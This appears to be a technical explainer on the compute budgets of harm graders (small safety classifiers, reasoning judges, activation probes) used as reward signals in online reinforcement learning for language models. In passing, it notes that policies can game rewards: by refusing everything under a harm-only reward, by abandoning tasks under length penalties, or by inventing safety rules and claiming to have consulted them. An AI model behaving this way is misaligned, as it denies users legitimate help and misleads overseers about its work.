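# Compute budgets for harm rewards in online reinforcement learning: small guards, large judges and cascades

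## How a harm grader fits into online reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The training is *online* when the current version of the model writes the responses, so a run needs new responses and new scores throughout.

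Developers use online reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics and programming, where a short program can often check the answer. They also use it to make models less likely to give harmful help, but no such program can check for harm. Telling whether a response about household chemicals is a safety warning or a recipe takes judgment, so a second model has to score it. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for its NeMo Gym training software, recommends a language model for nuanced safety or style criteria and a deterministic checker for exact answers and executable tests, because the checker is faster, cheaper and more stable.

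The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy or, for an agent that uses tools, the whole trajectory of actions. A *grader* is any model that scores rollouts, and the *harm reward* is the part of the training score that reflects how harmful a rollout is.

### One training step

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a loop in which the policy generates text, a reward model scores it, and the optimizer takes gradient steps. The loop repeats for thousands or millions of batches. In the version relevant here, one pass goes as follows.

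1. The training software draws a batch of prompts and samples G rollouts for each prompt. The rollouts for one prompt form a *group*.
2. The grader scores every rollout. The software combines the harm score with any other terms, such as helpfulness, into one reward per rollout.
3. The software subtracts a baseline from each reward. The difference is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. The optimizer changes the policy's weights, raising the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one.

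A simple baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. This is the leave-one-out method, RLOO for short, and *Long-MDR* (2026) gives the advantage of rollout i as

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

The baseline leaves out rollout i, so it does not depend on how that rollout turned out, and subtracting it can make the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the update as multiplying each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, then averaging over the group. This gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the rollout more likely. The older method PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. RLOO needs no critic, which saves memory.

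Suppose the prompt is a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the policy produces four rollouts. A lists the pairs to keep apart, B adds some vague detail, C describes the gas that mixing them produces and its effects, and D explains how to produce the gas on purpose. The reward is the negative of the harm score.

| Rollout | Harm score | Mean reward of the other three | Advantage | Advantage if the grader gives D only 0.1 |
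| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0 | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.37 | +0.27 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.33 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.80 | 0.00 |

With correct grades, the update pushes hard against D and mildly towards the rest. The last column shows the same group after one grading mistake. D now gets no push, and training discourages C, a harmless answer. In general, an error of size e in one reward moves that rollout's advantage by e and every other advantage in the group by e/(G−1) in the opposite direction. A larger group reduces the effect on each other rollout, but not on the misgraded one.

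If all four harm scores are equal, all four advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing about harm from a group that took four rollouts and four grades to produce. A grader with only two or three labels produces many such ties.

Some methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO, a popular relative of RLOO, normally does this. *Long-MDR* points out that RLOO skips the division, so its advantages keep the scale of the reward gap. If every harm score in the table were a tenth as large, so that D scored 0.09, the RLOO advantages would also be a tenth as large, but the normalized ones would not change. With normalization, a group with one dangerous answer and a group with four nearly identical harmless ones can therefore produce equally large policy updates, even though the update from the harmless group comes mostly from grader noise.

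The method can work with small groups. *Back to Basics* (2024) tested RLOO on language models with groups of two and four, and found average win-rates of 61.3 and 61.9 across three pairings of dataset and model. RAFT, which trains only on the best rollout of each group, reached 56.1 and 59.5 with the same number of samples. The rewards in those tests measured general response quality. Harm is rarer than differences in quality, so a group of two will seldom contain both a harmful rollout and a harmless one to compare.

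### Guards and judges

Two kinds of model do the grading. A *guard* is a small classifier built for safety. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a guard usually takes in a prompt, sometimes with the response, and gives a verdict using a taxonomy, which is a list of hazard types. The same paper puts current guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters, though *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one with 0.8 billion.

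Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its input consists of a task definition, the safety categories, the dialogue and formatting instructions. Its output is about a dozen tokens (words or pieces of words) giving a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category such as violence or self-harm, and whether the response was a refusal. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million labelled examples, so its definition of harm is largely stored in its weights. Other guards learned different taxonomies, so a developer who replaces one guard with another also changes which responses the reward penalizes.

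A *judge* is a large model, either general-purpose or tuned for safety, that reads the rollout along with a written set of safety rules (a *rulebook*) and usually reasons in text before giving its verdict. A developer can change what the judge punishes by editing the rulebook. NVIDIA gives the example of a judge for over-refusal, which means refusing safe requests such as how to kill a Linux process. When a rollout ends, the software pastes the prompt and response into a template and sends it to the judge, which may write up to 1,024 tokens. The software then searches the reply for one of two fixed labels and assigns a reward of 1.0 for "complied" or 0.0 for "refused".

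If the judge's reply contains neither label, or the call fails, the reward is 0.5 and training continues. NVIDIA lists timeouts during rollout batches as a common fault, with an overloaded judge as the likely cause. An overloaded judge can therefore fill groups with grades of 0.5 that carry no information, and those grades enter the baseline of every other rollout in the group.

One run can use both a guard model and a general model. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Qwen3Guard supplies the safety reward, which is up to 1.5 on harmful prompts, up to 0.5 on merely sensitive ones, and zero for an unsafe answer. The guard also adds 1.0 when the policy answers a sensitive prompt instead of refusing. A general model with 32 billion parameters checks whether the policy has made up safety rules and pretended to have looked them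 up. If it finds this, the whole reward becomes zero.

The bonus for answering is needed because a model trained on a harm reward alone can maximize it by refusing everything. Penalties on other behavior have the same problem. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Ioannis Antonoglou, chief technology officer of Reflection AI, says that a model under a naive penalty for long answers "will just learn to not solve the task".

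### Prefill and decode

Most of the difference in compute between a guard and a judge comes from how language models process text. In *prefill*, the model reads all the input tokens in parallel, which suits a GPU well. In *decode*, it writes the output one token at a time. Each new token needs its own pass through the model, which cannot start until the previous token exists. The model can therefore read a thousand tokens of rulebook and rollout in one pass, but it needs a thousand passes to write a thousand tokens of reasoning.

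In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a range of safety classifiers on batches of eight inputs. The classifiers below all have 8 billion parameters, so the differences between them are not due to size. The F1 score, out of 100, combines precision and recall in detecting harmful responses.

| Classifier | Tokens written | Time per input | F1 on responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 29 ms | 65.1 |
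| Qwen3Guard ("controversial" counts as unsafe) | 12 | 64 ms | 81.3 |
| GuardReasoner (reasons, then decides) | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, label only | 1 | 34 ms | 79.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, label and explanation | 236 | 1,193 ms | 79.1 |

GuardReasoner takes 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3 to give a verdict on the same input. There is a similar gap within YuFeng-XGuard, which gives its label in 34 milliseconds and then takes more than a second to write an explanation that cannot change the label. When the label is used as a training reward, the explanation is worth generating only if someone reads it.

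Output length can affect latency more than model size does. In the same tests by Liu and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner wrote 279 tokens and took 425 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, wrote three or four tokens and took 62 milliseconds. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter classifier that scores every label in one pass, without decoding any tokens.

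The accuracy column suggests that reasoning doesn't always make a guard more accurate. GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard 3 by 16 points, but Qwen3Guard matches GuardReasoner with a dozen tokens. Training data probably explains much of that. These comparisons are weak evidence about large judges, though, because a model many times bigger, given a detailed rulebook, may catch cases that no 8-billion-parameter classifier does. Such a judge also uses more compute for every token it reads or writes.

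### Tail objectives

Ordinary training improves the average reward, while a *tail objective* gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for instance by minimizing the mean harm score of the worst 5% of rollouts. This suits safety, where one set of working instructions for a poison matters more than a slight improvement in a thousand polite answers. But a grader that is good enough for average reward can be much too inaccurate for a tail objective, because training then depends on few grades. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts the worst 5% is 50 rollouts, so each of their grades counts for one fiftieth of the objective instead of one thousandth. The grader's scores also determine which 50 rollouts are in the tail. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 rollouts are truly harmful, and the grader catches them all but wrongly gives high harm scores to 3% of the harmless ones. About 29 harmless rollouts then enter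 the tail and make up more than half of it. If the grader misses a harmful rollout, that rollout drops out of the tail and has no effect on the objective.

### The size of current runs

The compute needed for grading mattered less when reinforcement learning was a brief last stage of training. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) concludes that on balance reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, used about 0.14 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 2.66 million for pre-training, a ratio of roughly 5%. The ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute is above 1.7 to 1 for Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, and Lambert estimates it at about 4 to 1 for Inkling 2 Small, from November. The lecture also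 shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

GPU-hours somewhat overstate the shift. As Lambert notes, they don't measure how busy the chips are, and reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours. GPU-hours are still the right unit for budgeting a grader, since an idle chip costs as much as a busy one.

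Beam provides the best public indication of scale. Marshall reports more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. That is about 41 rollouts a second and at most about 250 GPU-seconds per rollout, including the weight updates. A 30-millisecond guard call is negligible by comparison. A judge call that occupied one GPU for 25 seconds would add about a tenth to the compute used, or some 700,000 GPU-hours over the run.

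Beam was training on coding and agent tasks, which produce long rollouts. Much safety training uses ordinary chat prompts, where a rollout may be only a few hundred tokens. If a judge as large as the policy reasons for a thousand tokens about each of these responses, grading takes more compute than generating them and accounts for most of the run's compute.

Anyone planning such a run has four quantities to budget:

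- Calls per step, which is prompts times group size times calls per rollout. With 256 prompts and groups of eight, one call each makes 2,048. Some judges in NVIDIA's software make a separate call for every item on a list of criteria, and ten items would turn 2,048 calls into 20,480.
- Cost per call, in GPU time. It depends on the grader's size, the length of the rulebook and rollout, and above all on how much text the grader writes.
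- Waiting time, meaning how long the training GPUs stand idle because grades have not arrived. Even a slow grader causes little of this if it works on finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others.
- Grading error, with missed harms and false alarms counted separately, because they damage the update in different ways. A cascade, in which a guard scores everything and a judge sees only selected rollouts, tries to lower this error without paying for a judge call on every rollout.

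## Estimating the cost of one guard call and one judge call

For every token that a language model reads or writes, it does about two floating-point operations per active parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The active parameters are those that take part in processing that token, which in an ordinary *dense* model means all of them. One grading call therefore costs roughly

$$C \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times (T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}})$$

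operations, where T_in is the number of tokens the grader reads and T_out the number it writes. Suppose the instructions, rulebook, prompt and rollout come to 1,500 tokens. A teraFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Grader | Tokens written | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard, 1B parameters | a short label | 3 teraFLOP |
| Guard, 8B parameters | a short label | 24 teraFLOP |
| Judge, 37B active parameters | 1,000 of reasoning | 185 teraFLOP |

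The judge uses 111 teraFLOP for reading and 74 for writing. By this count, it uses about 8 times as much compute as the 8B guard and 62 times as much as the 1B guard.

The estimate leaves out attention, the mechanism that compares each token with all earlier ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) adds terms for it to the rule of thumb, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the cost of a token with L tokens of context as

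$$f(L) = 2N_{\text{active}} + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L .$$

For an 8B model with the shape of Llama 3.1 (32 layers, each with 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions), attention adds 2 or 3% to the compute needed to read 1,500 tokens. Attention compute grows with the square of the length, so on a 60,000-token agent trajectory it roughly doubles the total. The short formula is fine for chat rollouts, but a budget for grading long agent runs should include the attention term.

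### From operations to GPU time

A bigger omission is speed. A GPU reaches a much smaller share of its peak arithmetic rate in decode than in prefill, because in decode it has to load the model's weights from memory again for every new token. In prefill it loads each weight once and uses it on all 1,500 tokens.

*HARISSA* (2026) timed a 9B model on an NVIDIA A40, handling one request at a time. The model took 104 milliseconds to read a medical exam question and then 30 milliseconds for each token it wrote. At 16 bits per weight the model occupies 18 GB, and the A40's memory delivers just under 700 GB a second, so loading the weights alone takes about 26 of the 30 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak rate.

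Servers reduce this waste by decoding many responses in one batch, so that each load of the weights serves all of them. Decoding still tends to use the GPU poorly, partly because the GPU must also fetch each response's own stored attention state for every token.

An H100 has a peak of about 1,000 teraFLOP a second. If prefill achieves 40% of that and decode 5%, the 8B guard in the example needs 0.06 GPU-seconds. The judge needs 0.28 for prefill and 1.5 for decode, so it uses about 30 times as much GPU time as the guard, though only 8 times as many FLOP. If the judge generates 100 tokens a second, its verdict takes over ten seconds, more than 150 times as long as the guard's. The two utilization figures are guesses, and measurements from a real grader would be better.

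Published timings show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that GuardReasoner took 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3. On a 500-token input, it performs only about 1.6 times as many operations. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens and took a median of 10 seconds per verdict, while a label-only guard took 68 milliseconds.

Batching removes much of the difference. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) timed ARBITER, a guard that writes out the cases for "safe" and "unsafe" before deciding. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per input at batch size 1 and 0.66 seconds at batch size 50 on an H100. The batched time is still about ten times the 0.067 seconds that *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports for a baseline without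 reasoning on the same type of GPU.

### Measured speeds of current guards

Guard timings depend heavily on hardware, batch size and serving software, so a figure without these details is nearly useless. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists GuardReasoner at 26 to 36 milliseconds per input on an H100, as reported by GuardReasoner's developers. Liu and colleagues measured 425 to 792 milliseconds for the same model family at batch size 8. The lower range was probably calculated by dividing the time for a very large batch by the number of inputs in it.

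The table below adds timings from three papers. *Protect* (2025) ran guards on the serving software vLLM and limited their output to two tokens. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) presents a small encoder, a type of classifier that generates no tokens. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a guard that activates only a few billion of its parameters per token and outputs a single token.

| Guard | GPU | Batch size or load | Speed | Measured by |
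| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard, 7B | H100 | not stated | median 22 ms, 99th percentile 51 ms | *Protect* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | H100 | not stated | median 28 ms, 99th percentile 61 ms | *Protect* |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | A100 | 1 | 426 ms on 64 tokens, 486 ms on 1,024 | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | A100 | 16 | 19 inputs a second | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | A100 | 1 | 85 ms on 64 tokens, 314 ms on 1,024 | Zaratiana and colleagues |
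| ShieldGemma, 27B | A100 | 16 | 19.6 inputs a second | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | not stated | 8 | 33 ms per input | Liu and colleagues |
| Persona Guardrail | not stated | 5 to 50 requests a second | median 19 to 25 ms | *Persona Guardrail* |
| GLiNER Guard encoder | A100 | up to 64 | 194 requests a second, median 480 ms | *GLiNER Guard* |

On 1,024 tokens, ShieldGemma does about 55 teraFLOP against Qwen3Guard's 16, but it finishes in two thirds of the time because it writes one token and Qwen3Guard writes about a dozen. ShieldGemma takes 314 milliseconds, which means it runs at more than half of the A100's peak rate, so the formula predicts its speed quite well. At batch size 16 the two models are equally fast, because batching spreads Qwen3Guard's decoding time across calls while ShieldGemma has little idle capacity left to use.

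The Qwen3Guard latencies seem too high. An A100 can load 16 GB of weights in about 8 milliseconds, so generating a dozen tokens should take around 100 milliseconds plus the prefill. Better serving software would probably cut the latencies severalfold. Zaratiana and colleagues built a competing guard, so they had little reason to tune Qwen3Guard.

Zaratiana and colleagues' batched figures agree with those of Liu and colleagues. For the 8B model at batch size 8, they report 14 inputs a second, or 71 milliseconds per input, close to the 64 that Liu and colleagues found. For the 4B model, Zaratiana and colleagues report about 2.3 inputs a second at every batch size from 1 to 16. That row seems to count batches instead of inputs, because multiplying the rate by eight gives 53 milliseconds per input at batch size 8, and Liu and colleagues measured 54.

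The compute budget depends on GPU time, which can be much shorter than latency. In the last row of the table, a request to the GLiNER Guard encoder has a latency of 480 milliseconds under heavy load but uses only about 5 milliseconds of GPU time.

### Active and total parameters

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. Parts of each layer consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and the model routes each token through only a few of them. The model's total size is therefore a poor guide to how many operations it performs per token.

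OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are two judges tuned for safety. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active, and the larger has 117 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to Microsoft Foundry's model page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

| | Dense 8B guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations to read 1,500 tokens | 24 teraFLOP | 10.8 teraFLOP | 15.3 teraFLOP |
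| The same plus 1,000 tokens of reasoning | does not reason | 18 teraFLOP | 25.5 teraFLOP |
| Weights in memory at 16 bits each | 16 GB | 42 GB | 234 GB |
| Weights in memory at 4 bits each | 4 GB | 10.5 GB | 58.5 GB |

The 120b model uses fewer operations than the 8B guard to read the same rollout. It can write about 850 tokens of reasoning before its total operations match the guard's, and the 20b model can write more than 1,800.

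Memory use depends on the model's total parameter count, because the router may send any token to any expert. OpenAI distributes most of the gpt-oss weights at roughly four bits each, which lets the larger model fit on one 80 GB GPU. But that leaves much less room for the key-value caches of concurrent requests than an 8B guard would, so the GPU can decode fewer verdicts at a time.

Batching also reduces the advantage in decode. The 20b model has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token, so the GPU loads only those four when one response is in progress. With 32 responses and evenly spread routing, it loads nearly all the experts at every step, moving almost 21 billion weights instead of 3.6 billion. The 32 tokens share those loaded weights, but the active size still understates the memory traffic.

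The remaining variable is reasoning length, which the developer can partly control because both models offer low, medium and high effort. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) warns against comparing such models by tokens per second. One compressed derivative of gpt-oss-120b reasons at greater length than the original, which can cancel its per-token speed advantage. The useful measure for a grader is GPU-seconds per verdict at the effort setting the run will use.

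*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the models as time- and compute-intensive. It reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches, even though small classifiers select part of the content that the company's internal version reviews.

### Accuracy for the money

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three accuracy measures. In the multi-policy test, the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it classifies the text correctly under every one. The other two measures are F1 scores on public datasets.

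| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set (2022) | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The multi-policy scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. A model that was right 85% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 44% of the time. Safety training raised the 20b model's score on this test by 11.5 points. Moving up to the 120b model adds only 2.7 more, and nothing on the public datasets, so the smaller model looks like the better choice for most harm rewards.

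A trained guard may be better still. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a rulebook. Results on ToxicChat are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues measured 82.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B with "controversial" counted as safe, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* lists 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier of under 1 billion parameters trained on that dataset. The tests used different prompts, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but the models that use less compute are at least competitive.

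But the labels have to match the task. The same paper reports results for one guard design trained on different datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 83.7 on ToxicChat but 73.8 on another benchmark, WildGuardMix, where the version trained on WildGuardMix scored 88.9. A reasoning judge makes most sense when the rulebook is new, or changes too often for anyone to collect labels. These scores come from classifying user prompts, and accuracy on the responses of a policy in training could be quite different.

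### Activation probes

An *activation probe* uses the least compute of any grader. It is a very small classifier that reads the activations of a model that is already running. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand, operations per token. A separate 4B model needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. In their tests on a fixed set of attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such a probe nearly matched a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

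This estimate applies only if the activations are available. In online reinforcement learning, the policy produces them as it writes each rollout, but the generation software has to pass them to the probe. Otherwise, some model must reread the finished text to produce activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) fed conversations from small models through a 32B model for this purpose, and concluded that probes have a more limited practical advantage in that setting. Rereading 1,500 tokens with a 32B model takes 96 teraFLOP by the formula, four times as much as the 8B guard.

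A smaller classifier that reads a model's activations avoids most of that compute. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the activations of an unmodified 4B model and reported an average F1 of 86.7, against 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B. The classifier was trained on data from the same seven benchmarks used to test it, which probably explains part of its lead. The paper also estimates that a guard that writes a four-token label does about four times as many operations as the classifier. That seems too high, because once the input has been processed, four more tokens add less than 1% to the operations in a 1,500-token call, so the classifier mainly saves decoding time.

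Small classifiers can also be slow, even though they do few operations. *ADTGuard* (2026), which checks internal states at every token, added about 2.3 milliseconds per generated token on an A800 at batch size 1. Over a 1,000-token rollout, that adds 2.3 seconds, far longer than an 8B guard needs to read the finished text. *PGuard* (2026) shows that careful engineering can avoid this delay. With eight concurrent requests, its built-in guard lowered output throughput by only 1.2 to 1.8%.

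*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on how one particular checkpoint represents its inputs. Each training update changes the policy a little, so a probe fitted before the run may become less accurate as the run goes on. Reading the activations of a separate, frozen model prevents this but requires an extra prefill.

### The price of 100 million calls

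Beam's training run produced over 100 million rollouts, so 100 million calls is a realistic number for a large run. Each call below has 1,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, as in the judge example.

The cheaper of the two providers in OpenRouter's November 2026 price listing for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. For a frontier judge, the bills in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) imply that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens in August 2026, and that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.50 and $3.

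| Grader | Per call | 100 million calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.0003 | $30,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.004 | $375,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.015 | $1.5 million |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frontier judge, costs about 50 times as much as the small reasoning guard. Output accounts for four fifths of the judge's bill and two thirds of the guard's, so halving the reasoning would save $600,000 on the judge and $10,000 on the guard. Discounts for repeated input, such as a rulebook included in every call, reduce only the input cost, which is the smaller part of each bill.

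Running a label-only guard on the developer's own hardware costs even less. At 0.06 GPU-seconds per call, the 8B guard would take about 1,700 GPU-hours for all 100 million calls, or $5,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, Beam's seven million GPU-hours would cost $21 million. Even the frontier judge would add about 7% to the cost of a run like that, though it would add a far larger share to a run on short chat responses.

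Estimating from list prices also means assuming that the provider can keep up with the calls. OpenRouter's faster provider generates 603 tokens a second and the cheaper one 212, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning take under two seconds instead of almost five. The faster provider charges $41,250 for the same 100 million calls, and its uptime was 81.3% over the three days before the listing. Without retries or a backup provider, many rollouts in a training run that used it would not get a real grade.

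## Sizing and scheduling the grader so that training does not wait

A judge that uses little compute per call can still make a run much longer, because the software cannot compute advantages until the grades arrive. The wait depends on how many calls each step makes, how fast the grader handles them, and how much grading happens while the policy is still generating.

### Step time and pool size

The number of calls in one step is

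$$K = P \times G \times c \times v ,$$

where P is the number of prompts, G the group size, c the number of criteria that the judge grades in separate calls, and v the number of repeated votes on each criterion. Extra votes are easy to overlook. One of NVIDIA's judge servers, which compares two texts, can make a second call with the texts swapped, to detect a preference for whichever comes first. That option doubles K.

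If the whole grader delivers μ verdicts per second, grading takes T_grade = K/μ seconds. The developer should measure μ on realistic rollouts, with as many concurrent requests as the run will send, because batching can change μ by a factor of ten or more.

With *synchronous* grading, the grader starts when every rollout has finished, so the three stages add up:

$$T_{\text{sync}} = T_{\text{rollout}} + T_{\text{grade}} + T_{\text{update}} .$$

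With *asynchronous* grading, each rollout goes to the grader as soon as it is complete, so grading overlaps with generation:

$$T_{\text{async}} \approx \max(T_{\text{rollout}},\, T_{\text{grade}}) + T_{\text{tail}} + T_{\text{update}} .$$

T_tail covers the parts of a step that cannot overlap. At the start, the grader has nothing to grade, and at the end, the trainer waits for the verdict on the last response. Even a huge judge pool cannot make this wait shorter than the time needed for one verdict, which was over ten seconds for the reasoning judge in the previous section.

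To keep T_grade below T_rollout, the grader needs about

$$n = \frac{K \times g}{u \times T_{\text{rollout}}}$$

To keep pace with generation, a grader needs N × g / (u × T) GPUs, where N is the number of grader calls per training step, g is the GPU time per call at full load, u is the share of the time that the grader is busy, and T is the generation time per step. Suppose a step has 256 prompts in groups of eight, with one call per rollout, for 2,048 calls in total. Generation takes 150 seconds and u is 0.7. The 8B guard from the previous section, at 0.06 GPU-seconds per call, needs two GPUs. The judge with 37 billion active parameters, at 1.78 GPU-seconds per call, needs 35. If each copy of the judge needs eight GPUs, the pool has to grow to 40. Three votes per rollout would triple the calls and raise the requirement from 35 GPUs to 105, before rounding up to whole copies.

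Rollout lengths determine how much time the grader has to catch up. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and judge-graded tasks, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. Three quarters of the responses were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the limit. In such a run, the grader can score most of the batch while a few long rollouts continue. In safety training on short chat answers, the longest rollouts finish much sooner after the rest, so a slow judge delays training more.

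### A measured case

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed both kinds of grading in the same training setup. Their reward measured the quality of writing, instruction following and decision support rather than harm, but the grading resembles that of a judge with a detailed rulebook. Before training, a model writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. During training, the judge marks every criterion separately as "yes", "part" or "no" and gives the response an overall score out of ten. Short programs check exact requirements such as length.

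Each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses each, or 512 responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The policy had 16 H800 GPUs, and the judge service had another 16. The baseline used only rule-based rewards. The times below are averages over the first 100 steps, and the last column multiplies the step time by the number of GPUs.

| Reward | Rollout and grading | Update and other work | Whole step | Increase | GPU-seconds, at most |
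| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | | 5,008 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judge, synchronous | 156 + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% | 18,016 |
| Same judge, asynchronous | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% | 14,368 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B judge, asynchronous | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% | 10,784 |

With the slower judge, overlap saved 114 seconds a step. The equation without its tail term predicts 407 seconds (247 for grading plus 160 for the update), 42 less than the measured time. Part of the gap is the time before the first responses finished. The judge probably also ran less efficiently on small batches early in the step.

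Grading 512 responses took 247 seconds on 16 GPUs, or 7.7 GPU-seconds per response. To finish within the 156 seconds that generation took, the service would have needed at least 26 GPUs, or a judge 1.6 times as fast.

When Weng and colleagues tried a faster judge, grading added only 25 seconds to the rollout stage. Both judges activate about 3 billion parameters per token, so the operation count per token does not explain the difference in speed. The slower judge may produce longer reasoning, or the serving software may run it less efficiently. The faster judge is also less accurate. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader can pick out the best response, the full reward scored 78.1 with the faster judge and 85.1 with the slower one. The gap was much smaller on the safety questions, 90.4 against 92.2, so the faster judge looks like a good choice for a harm reward.

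The percentages in the table measure elapsed time and leave out the second set of GPUs. With the faster judge, a step takes 7.7% longer but occupies 32 GPUs instead of 16, so its GPU-seconds rise by up to 115%. With the slower judge, they rise by up to 187%, even with asynchronous grading. These are upper bounds because several jobs shared the judge service and could use it when this run did not. For the same reason, Weng and colleagues leave the judge out of their published totals of 672 to 1,728 GPU-hours per run, so a budget based on those totals would need to add the GPU-hours used for grading.

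### When separate judge GPUs slow training down

If the policy and the slower judge had taken turns on the same 16 GPUs, and swapping the models in and out of memory had taken no time, a step would still have taken 563 seconds. It would have used only 9,008 GPU-seconds, 37% less than asynchronous grading on 32 GPUs. Asynchronous grading shortens the step by adding hardware, but it can lengthen the step when the total number of GPUs is fixed.

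Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *StageBreaker* when they trained video generators. Their judges were vision-language models that reason at length about each clip. In the default arrangement, all six GPUs generated videos, then graded them, then updated the policy. In the asynchronous arrangement, two GPUs ran only the judge and four did everything else. This reduced training speed by 20 to 29%, so each step took up to 41% longer.

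In a trace of one configuration, the two judge GPUs were idle for 64% of the step, mostly while the policy was updating. The four policy GPUs each had to generate and train on six videos instead of four, and after generating them, they waited for the last grades for 13% of the step. Altogether, 30% of the GPU time was idle.

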